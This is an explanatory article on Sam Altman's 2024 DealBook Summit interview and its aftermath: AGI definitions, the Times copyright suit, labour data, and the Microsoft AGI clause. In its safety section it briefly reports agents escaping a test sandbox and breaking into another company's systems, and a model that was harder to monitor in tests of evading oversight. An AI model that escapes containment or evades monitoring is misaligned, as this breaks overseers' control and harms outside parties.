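# Sam Altman's interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin at the 2024 DealBook Summit

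## The interview and OpenAI's situation in December 2024

On 4 December 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave an on-stage interview to the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin at the DealBook Summit, The New York Times's annual conference for business and political leaders. Altman predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come sooner than most people think and matter much less. He also took questions on safety, OpenAI's partner Microsoft, his former ally Elon Musk and OpenAI's move toward a for-profit structure.

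Altman, then 39, had been president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 and took him back within a week. Sorkin is a business columnist at the Times and founded DealBook, its financial news service. He and Altman spoke before an audience at Jazz at Lincoln Center, a concert venue in Manhattan, and the Times released the conversation the next day as a 36-minute episode, DealBook Summit's *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024). Other speakers in that year's podcast series, DealBook Summit (2024), included Prince Harry and Serena Williams.

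The episode notes define AGI as "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do". OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines it more narrowly as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A machine could therefore meet the Charter's definition without being able to do everything the human brain can do.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it added a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns, and Microsoft became a major investor, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other AI developers* (2023). The nonprofit kept control of the company. By the interview, Microsoft was the main backer, in a deal worth about $13 billion, and an October 2024 funding round had raised another $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation, according to a summary of Variety's *OpenAI CEO Altman* (2024). Musk,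 a co-founder and early donor, was running a competitor, xAI, and suing OpenAI over its turn toward profit.

### The conversation

Video Highlight's *The Next Frontier*, a machine-made outline of the video, lists the topics in order. Altman and Sorkin began with the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, two years earlier, then discussed what Altman expected of 2025, chiefly agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Altman dismissed reports that progress was slowing and promised a product launch or demonstration on each of the next twelve weekdays. He named computing power, data and algorithms as the inputs to progress and thought that each could partly replace another. For example, better data lowers the need for computing power, and more computing power can generate synthetic data. Sorkin then turned to Microsoft. Altman denied that the partnership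 was breaking down, though he admitted to strains, and said that OpenAI did not need to become good at building massive data centers. Keegan quotes these remarks in *Sam Altman denies OpenAI’s Microsoft deal is falling apart, teases product launches*.

AGI came up only after this, followed by safety, where Altman defended OpenAI's practice of releasing its systems in steps. When the talk moved to competitors, he compared AI to the transistor, an invention that ended up in everything. He and Sorkin then discussed Musk and his influence with the incoming Trump administration, and an allegation that OpenAI had discouraged its investors from funding rivals. Altman explained why a nonprofit had come to need so much capital, and McKay's *OpenAI's Altman* quotes him as saying of its future structure that "nothing is decided". Sorkin asked why he held no shares in the company. They went on to the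 copyright lawsuits and ended with the child Altman was expecting.

### The exchange about the Times's lawsuit

At the time of the interview, Sorkin's employer, The New York Times, was suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The suit, filed in December 2023, accused them of infringing the Times's copyright by training AI systems on its articles. Both companies relied on fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The Associated Press report published by Fortune as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says it would be ‘profoundly un-American’* (2024) has the fullest account of what the two men said and where the case stood that week. The day before the interview, lawyers for both sides had spent more than four hours with a magistrate judge, working out how each would collect evidence from the other. A lawyer for the newspapers said there that they had confirmed the use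 of millions of articles in training.

To explain the defence, Altman said, "If an AI reads something — a physics textbook — it can learn physics," and added that it can then use the knowledge for other things, as a human can. He said he did not believe in being rude as a guest in someone else's house, then said the Times was "on the wrong side of history in many ways". Sorkin answered, "We could discuss and debate that and we’ll do that, I think, in court," and the audience laughed.

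Altman also wanted new ways for creators to earn money from AI. McKay reported that he proposed micropayments (very small automatic payments) and an opt-in system for the use of a person's name and likeness, while insisting that AI had a "right to learn". In Video Highlight's outline, the payments go to creators whose likeness or style an AI system uses. This would pay people for some of a model's output but would not pay a newspaper for the articles used to train it, and that use is the main grievance in the Times's suit.

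Altman later returned to the idea in a form better suited to news. In an interview with Nicholas Thompson, excerpted in Werdmuller's *Why micropayments can't save news*, he imagined a user's agent paying 17 cents to read and summarise an article, and the user paying perhaps a dollar to read it in full. Publishers would earn something when an agent consults their work, but still nothing for training.

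### Where the suit stands

The court has not yet decided whether the training was fair use. In March 2025, federal district judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan narrowed the case but let its main copyright claims proceed, according to Michigan Public's *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025). The following month, a dozen similar suits were combined before him. He has since dismissed further claims, most recently in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

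Much of the litigation in between concerned ChatGPT users' conversations, which the Times wanted to search for copied text and attempts to get around its paywall. OpenAI says the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The court ordered the company to hand over 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI denounced the order as an invasion of privacy, but the sample has since helped its defence.

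On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* compares the filings. OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 in which ChatGPT had reproduced an article's text verbatim, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The publishers' experts found slightly lower rates. The publishers focused on the copying that took place before any user typed a question. They assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, about six million of them Times articles, but OpenAI says their experts can tie only 6.3 million of the works to training. One set of copies came from a research archive of more than 1.8 million Times articles that OpenAI had licensed only for non-commercial use.

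The low rate of verbatim copying is good evidence that people do not use ChatGPT to read Times articles for free. It does little to show whether OpenAI needed permission to copy those articles, or whether a chatbot's paraphrase keeps readers away from the newspaper's site. American judges weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. This dispute is mostly about the first and the last.

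On the purpose of the use, the companies make the same argument as Altman did with his textbook comparison. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises their claims that the models learn from the works without reproducing them, and that nobody can own a reported fact. The publishers replied on 23 October, in a brief described in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They argue that a chatbot trained on news articles, and able to look up more of them, serves the same purpose as the articles, which is to deliver news to readers. They add that the defendants copied the articles whole, and that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news to generalize. The textbook comparison is strongest where a model takes facts from a text, since nobody can own facts. It is weaker elsewhere,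 because a student has usually bought the book or borrowed it from a library that did, and does not go on to answer physics questions for hundreds of millions of people.

The two sides' economists disagree about the effect on the market. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert, Avi Goldfarb, found that people who started using ChatGPT visited the publishers' sites no less than before, and OpenAI notes that the Times's revenue has risen. The publishers cite an estimate by the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that by June 2025 OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back to a site, compared with 18 for Google. They also argue "market dilution", the theory that large numbers of cheap machine-written articles harm the market for human-written ones even if none copies a particular original. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles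 would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's prices. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, objects that the theory runs against copyright precedent and that a rule made for AI would end up applying beyond it. Kang wrote for Authors Alliance, which filed a brief on OpenAI's side.

OpenAI also makes an argument in court that fits poorly with Altman's remarks on stage, where he favoured an opt-in for name and likeness. It contends that publishers gave an implied licence for ChatGPT's browsing feature to copy their pages until they blocked it in robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner sets out what automated programs may fetch. The Times did not put a hard block in place until April 2024, about a year after OpenAI announced the feature. The publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" regime.

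Earlier rulings give OpenAI some support. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training AI models on copyrighted books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times argues that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their products. It says Judge Stein should look instead to the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court above him. *Kadrey* is also a mixed precedent for OpenAI, because the publishers took their market dilution theory from that ruling.

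The federal government has also sided with OpenAI. In a September 2026 brief, the United States (2026) argued that a misunderstanding of fair use would "thwart such creative and scientific progress" as language models were already producing. One of its examples was OpenAI's announcement that a model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. On 6 November Stein allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs, Hendrix reports. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and the Hollywood writers' and actors' unions joined briefs for the plaintiffs, while the American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed the companies. If Stein does not decide the case on the written filings, a trial could follow in 2027.

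### How the press covered the interview

News outlets focused on different parts of the 36-minute interview. The Associated Press and The Washington Times (2024) led with Musk, while Keegan, at the business site Sherwood, led with Microsoft. At The Verge, Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* focused on AGI and accused Altman of trying to lower expectations. In *Sam Altman, AI’s biggest star*, Morrow analyzed Altman's answers on safety for CNN. Altman was confident that researchers and governments would cope with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but Morrow thought this amounted to "a lot of assuming".

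Headlines disagreed on whether Altman had been reassuring or alarming. The Times titled its edited excerpt *Sam Altman downplays the dangers of AI*, a headline that Telecom Live reposted. The trade press was more alarming, as in Deadline's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Warns Of Rapid Disruption From “Superintelligence”* (2024). Each headline fits half of Altman's answer, because he expected little economic change in the first years after AGI and possibly a great deal later. Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* called the answer a "flip-flop" and contrasted it with his May 2023 Senate testimony, in which he had urged lawmakers to regulate AI.

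Some of the coverage was wrong. Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* ends the key sentence with "it won't matter much less", which reverses its meaning. Heath quotes it as "it will matter much less", and only that version fits Altman's next remarks, that the world would go on in mostly the same way. It also fits Windows Central's own summary of the interview, in which AGI makes "surprisingly little" difference to society. Heath made a smaller mistake by attributing to OpenAI's Charter the claim that AGI would "automate the great majority of intellectual labor", which is not the Charter's definition.

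Variety's error spread further because other outlets repeated it. In the summary of Variety's report, Altman predicts the first examples of AGI by 2025. A garbled repost of the full article, vandavasi.in's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says The Reach of AI ‘Superintelligence’*, shows how this probably happened. In the repost, the prediction of AGI is followed immediately by a description of systems that take on a complex task and use various tools to complete it. In Keegan's direct quotation, those words describe agents, which Altman said he expected the following year. The Variety article, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Arrival of AI ‘Superintelligence’* (Spangler, 2024), also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although Altman had placed a long stretch of development between them. International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Predicts Superintelligence Will Threaten Jobs*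 cited Variety in reporting that profound economic and social change could begin within a year, whereas Altman had told Sorkin that the disruption would take longer than people think.

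## The claim that AGI would come sooner and matter less

Altman told Sorkin, "My guess is we will hit AGI sooner than most people in the world ..." and "it will matter much less." In the explanation that followed, which Heath also quotes, Altman said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment". Once someone builds AGI, he said, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", with faster growth, and there is then "a long continuation" before superintelligence.

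The prediction depends on AGI being near, society changing slowly, and the worst dangers coming later, during the transition from AGI to superintelligence.

### The argument

Altman based his case that AGI was near on the pace of progress, which he insisted was not slowing. According to Video Highlight, he said that recent gains came more from better algorithms than from extra computing power, though he thought the other inputs were useless without computing power. He expected agents in 2025 that would handle the kinds of tasks people give to a capable human. He gave Sorkin no date for AGI. McKay took him to mean within a few years, and Heath noted that Altman had recently hinted at 2025.

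Altman's prediction that AGI would "matter much less" applied only to the first years. He expected the economic effects to lag because "there's a lot of inertia in society". In the first couple of years after AGI, he said, "maybe not that much changes. And then maybe a lot changes." According to Video Highlight's outline, he also expected the later disruption to be more intense than people anticipate, and thought that workers would find new jobs, as they had after earlier technological revolutions.

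The premise about safety depends on a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. Altman had written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two or three thousand days after the interview would fall between 2030 and 2033. On that timeline, if AGI came in 2025 or 2026, researchers and governments would have at least three years to prepare for anything more dangerous.

### What "AGI" has to mean

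Whether AGI could matter little depends on the definition. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. If such a system also cost less than the people it outperformed, a company that ignored it would pay more for worse results and lose customers to competitors that used it, so the effects would be unlikely to stay small for long. Altman's forecast therefore requires either a weaker AGI than the Charter describes or a long delay between its invention and its use.

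Heath thought Altman had weakened the definition of AGI. Nearly two years earlier, OpenAI had written that AGI could "elevate humanity", and now Altman expected most people to barely notice it. Heath argued that OpenAI's leaders now used "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. The Verge had heard that OpenAI planned to combine its language models and declare the result AGI, and Heath pointed out that an early declaration would help the company in its dealings with Microsoft. The Verge's podcast that week, *AGI is coming and nobody cares* (2024), called Altman's remarks an "about-face".

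The best reply is that a capability can arrive years before its economic effect. Electric motors took decades to raise productivity in factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings around them. OpenAI made a similar case a year after the interview in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), remarking on "how much daily life just kept going" after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The comparison with AGI is weaker than it looks, because holding a conversation is far from doing most of the work people are paid for.

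Inertia explains why the economy might barely react to AGI at first, but not why the safety concerns should also wait. Someone can misuse a powerful system the day it becomes available, whatever the rest of society is doing. In a 2023 post that Beebom compared with Altman's remarks, OpenAI itself associated AGI with "serious risk". On safety, then, Heath's reading is more convincing: the AGI Altman described to Sorkin was milder than the AGI his company had warned about.

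Altman's later statements loosened the term further. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported that he told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". He preferred OpenAI's five-level scale, and said that some people could be found to call each level AGI. In December 2025 he proposed defining superintelligence as a system that does a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory than any person can, even one assisted by AI. That bar is well above the Charter's bar for AGI. The old meaning of AGI now falls between the two terms, whereas Heath supposed it had simply moved to the new one.

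### Whether AGI has arrived

In early January 2025, a month after the interview, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term. Rumours spread that the company had already done so. On 20 January he wrote on X, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," and told fans to cut their expectations by a factor of 100, according to Fortune (2025).

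OpenAI did release agents in 2025, beginning that January with Operator, which could use a web browser, but adoption was slower. In September 2026, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that letting an AI operate a computer was still not a mainstream part of most people's work.

By the end of 2025 Altman was treating AGI as something in the past. "AGI kinda went whooshing by," he said in an interview that Kantrowitz (2025) published as *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* on 18 December, about a year after the DealBook Summit. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him at greater length. He said "it didn't change the world that much", or would only in the long term. He also said of AGI that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's Charter had defined it in 2018. His "proposal" was that everyone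 agree to say AGI had passed, and he named no system that had met a standard for it.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He told reporters that he had once expected a single big moment, but AGI had come in bits and pieces. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoted his answer when asked whether this was a formal declaration: he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

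Astra's results are strong evidence against the idea that progress had stalled. Forlini reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 66 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with a more elaborate set of tools. OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent. But a reasoning test is poor evidence that a system meets the Charter's definition, which is about paid work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI left one of its benchmarks of economic work out of the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites a different OpenAI definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", which is easier to claim to have met and harder to test.

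Better evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how far agents had taken over its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

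The percentages are the share of tasks that agents completed without human help. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. An agent that fails at more than half of the tasks a researcher would finish in a morning does not yet outperform researchers in the Charter's sense, and research is only one occupation. But the success rate doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones.

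Altman was right about agents and that nothing was about to stop progress, though most people adopted agents later than he implied. Whether AGI has arrived still depends on who defines it. OpenAI's leaders say that it has, or nearly has, but their own figures fall short of the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

### Jobs and the economy in 2026

So far the American labour market fits Altman's forecast of inertia. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs considers the layoffs only delayed and expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. *A weakening labor market* (Gould) reports that employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment edged down to 4.0 percent. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes,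 2026) sets that finding beside an estimate by Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work. If he is right, AI is already capable of such work and employers have yet to act on it.

The clearest sign of an effect is in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, compares occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks, especially among the young. People in those occupations take longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing jobs any faster than before. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI may be slowing hiring without raising overall unemployment.

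Other economists looked for the same effect among new graduates, the group that many expected AI to hurt first. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, had warned that the class of 2026 might face its highest unemployment in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly American household survey for June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even when the economists counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

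The two studies can both be right. Kaymak measured a gradual change across occupations over almost four years, while Fairlie and Wu looked for a jump in a single summer. One weakness of Kaymak's comparison is that interest rates were also rising when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and some of the exposed occupations are in industries that had hired heavily when borrowing was cheap. Together, the studies suggest a small effect that falls mainly on people looking for work.

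These figures confirm Altman's forecast only if AGI has arrived. If it arrived in 2025, his "first couple of years" run to the end of 2027, and he has been right so far. If Astra was the first AGI, the labour market has had three months to react. If no system yet meets the Charter's definition, a calm labour market is what one would expect, and it is no evidence of what happens after AGI arrives. Employment figures also can't test his prediction that growth would speed up.

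The length of the delay is also in dispute. The labour economist Guy Berger expects the changes to take "years and probably decades", with abrupt transitions in one role after another. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) does not expect lasting mass unemployment. At the Astra launch, Brockman gave reporters a reason why AI might spread faster than older technologies. Until now, he said, programmers have had to write a connector between an AI system and each piece of software, but an agent that can use a computer works with the software a company already has. Offices may therefore avoid much of the rebuilding that factory owners had to do for the electric motor.

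### The safety answers

Sorkin asked Altman whether he had any faith that the government, "or somebody", would work out how to avoid the existential threats from superintelligent systems. Altman said the smartest people in the world would work on the technical problems. He called himself "a little bit too optimistic by nature", but assumed they would succeed with help from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. He said even technically safe superintelligence would need "global coordination" between governments. He assumed they would "rise to the occasion", though he said "it seems challenging".

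Sorkin also raised criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. According to Video Highlight's outline, Altman pointed to the company's record of making its systems acceptably safe and to iterative deployment, which means releasing AI in steps so that society can adapt and developers can learn from how people use it.

At CNN, Morrow compared all this to trusting ExxonMobil to solve the climate crisis, and objected that international policymaking works "slowly, inefficiently and often not at all". Her complaint about assumptions is fair, and Altman's own wording strengthens it, because he said that both researchers and governments have to succeed. If each independently had an 80 percent chance, the chance of both succeeding would be 64 percent. Her criticism is less fair to iterative deployment, which is a working method with a record that others can check. She also passed over how openly Altman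 admitted that he was making assumptions.

Events in 2026 give some support to his hope that AI would help. Earlier models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. But Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and OpenAI called the decline serious. Governments and companies still coordinate little. OpenAI gave Astra to the American government for review under a voluntary framework, but neither side has published the terms, and Brockman declined to describe the process.

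Iterative deployment, the gradual release of AI systems, teaches developers about faults that appear once people use a product, but it cannot protect outsiders from a system still under development. Altman did not discuss this problem with Sorkin. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during pre-release testing its agents had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards added monitoring, isolated its training environments further and delayed Astra.

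The breach also counts against Altman's claim that many safety concerns would come only after AGI. It happened within months of AGI if AGI had already gone "whooshing by", and before AGI if it had not. Astra is further evidence against the claim. It is the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Altman can still say that the gravest danger, losing control of a superintelligence, lies ahead, and he told Sorkin only that "a lot" of the concerns would come later.

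In 2024 Altman had assumed that safety research would keep up, but by 2026 he was prepared to hold products back until it did. In the week of Astra's launch, he told Axios that OpenAI's releases would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*), alignment being the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He still thought things had "gone quite well so far", and said his caution came more from the speed of progress than from the one incident. Later that month he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

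### The length of the passage to superintelligence

Of Altman's premises, the "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence has held up worst. His argument from inertia applies to ordinary companies and public institutions, which take years to change how they work. AI laboratories adopt new models at once and use them to help build the next ones. A system that barely affects the rest of the economy could therefore still bring superintelligence closer.

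This seems to be happening. OpenAI says its agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the acceleration by calling for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown across the industry. In November METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a study of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

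Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that nothing gets in the way, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the longer research tasks. But even if reaching superintelligence takes three times as long, it will happen before 2030, the earliest date that Altman's "few thousand days" suggested.

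Altman no longer describes a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances beyond human understanding and control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he now wants limits on how fast and how far AI systems may improve themselves. He said his confidence that companies could begin full self-improvement without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high".

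## Microsoft, the AGI clause and the for-profit restructuring

When Sorkin brought up reports that OpenAI's $13 billion partnership with Microsoft was in danger, Altman answered, "I don't think we're disentangling." He added, "I will not pretend that there are no misalignments or challenges," but overall he called the partnership "a tremendously positive thing for both companies", as Keegan quotes him. According to Video Highlight's outline, he also conceded occasional tension over how the partners allocated resources.

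There was considerable tension between OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2024 the Times had interviewed 19 people familiar with the relationship, and Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?* quotes the newspaper's findings at length. OpenAI employees complained that Microsoft was not giving them enough computing power, and some said it would be Microsoft's fault if a rival built AGI first. OpenAI expected its computing costs to rise from at least $5.4 billion in 2024 to $37.5 billion a year by 2029. Microsoft feared depending too much on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said privately that Altman's firing in 2023 shocked him, and in March 2024 the company paid at least $650 million to hire most of the staff of Inflection, an OpenAI competitor.

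### How the AGI clause worked

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. In exchange it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to its technology, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology site that went through the court files in Musk's lawsuit. In its announcement that year, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI spoke of licensing only "some of our pre-AGI technologies".

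Microsoft could therefore build products on OpenAI's models until OpenAI's board decided that AGI had arrived. Microsoft would then lose its rights to the AGI and to whatever OpenAI developed afterwards. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page contract, which became public at the trial of Musk's suit in 2026, defines AGI in nearly the same words as the Charter.

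The clause was meant to stop a company like Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to the Times article quoted in Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*. It also suited OpenAI's legal form as a nonprofit. OpenAI could sell a company the rights to ordinary software, but because its mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, it had good reason not to sell the rights to AGI in advance.

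The Charter gave the board a lot of discretion because it does not specify which jobs count or how to measure performance in them. In 2023 the companies added a financial test, which The Decoder says they called "sufficient AGI". The Information revealed the details in December 2024, a few weeks after the interview. Under this test, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

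The figure follows from the capped-profit structure. Microsoft would lose access to the technology only once the technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft and the other early investors everything they were due. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire's account of Nadella's testimony.

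### Whether a lower bar for AGI offered a way out

In his article on the interview, Heath called the clause an "escape hatch" and found it convenient for OpenAI that AGI, not superintelligence, would trigger it. If OpenAI's leaders could call a modest system AGI, they could leave an expensive profit-sharing arrangement early.

The suspicion had some basis. The Times had reported that OpenAI executives had come to see the clause as "a path to a better contract". OpenAI alone could decide whether to declare AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2025 Microsoft asked OpenAI to remove the clause and OpenAI refused, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025).

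Other reports from December 2024 fit the theory less well. On 6 December, two days after the interview, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to drop the clause. Reuters' *OpenAI aims to attract more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* gives the motive as unlocking future investment. OpenAI probably wouldn't offer to remove the clause if it were about to use it to exit, but it might well offer to give it up in return for concessions. The report is therefore evidence that OpenAI wasn't planning to exit, but not that it wasn't using the clause as leverage.

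The $100 billion test is a bigger problem for Heath's argument. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024. Because the test concerned the ability to earn the money, the board would not have had to wait for actual profits, but it would have needed a believable forecast of them. Altman's remarks to Sorkin would have made such a forecast harder to produce, since a system that leaves the world going on "in mostly the same way" is unlikely to earn $100 billion in profit. His prediction that AGI would come soon did help OpenAI in the negotiations, because Microsoft then had to take the threat of a declaration seriously.

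OpenAI's later conduct is also evidence against a planned escape. When Altman said in December 2025 that AGI had gone "whooshing by", declaring AGI could still have taken valuable rights from Microsoft, but OpenAI did not declare it. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the procedure for recognising it had not changed. Heath was right that the clause gave OpenAI power over Microsoft, but OpenAI used that power to bargain and never tried to leave.

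### The expert panel and the end of the clause

Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI could not restructure without its consent. In 2025 Microsoft gave that consent in exchange for changes to the AGI clause. Under the agreement, announced on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft also kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Losing access to those models had been the main threat to Microsoft in the original clause.

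A declaration would still have mattered. The table compares the terms with those of the next agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026.

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | Not mentioned |
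| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power, though these were far above what the leading models of the time needed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected that neither company had published the panel's criteria or said who would sit on it. Both chief executives had also disparaged the concept of AGI, which they were now tying money to. Nadella had said that a company claiming an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and Altman had said in August that AGI was "not a super useful term". The panel did address Microsoft's old fear, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone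 whether it had reached AGI.

In early 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft were in a dispute over exclusivity. OpenAI wanted to sell its models through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft threatened to sue if necessary to stop it, Semafor reported. The companies settled the dispute with an agreement in April. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud, and in return Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling OpenAI's products.

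OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI, and Microsoft's version opens with the same text. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause was dead. GeekWire later reported that the companies had removed it. Under the new terms, a declaration of AGI cannot end the payments, but the total OpenAI pays is capped, reportedly at $38 billion.

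As a result, Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" in September 2026 had no effect on Microsoft's rights. But part of Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in 2026 could reportedly still depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

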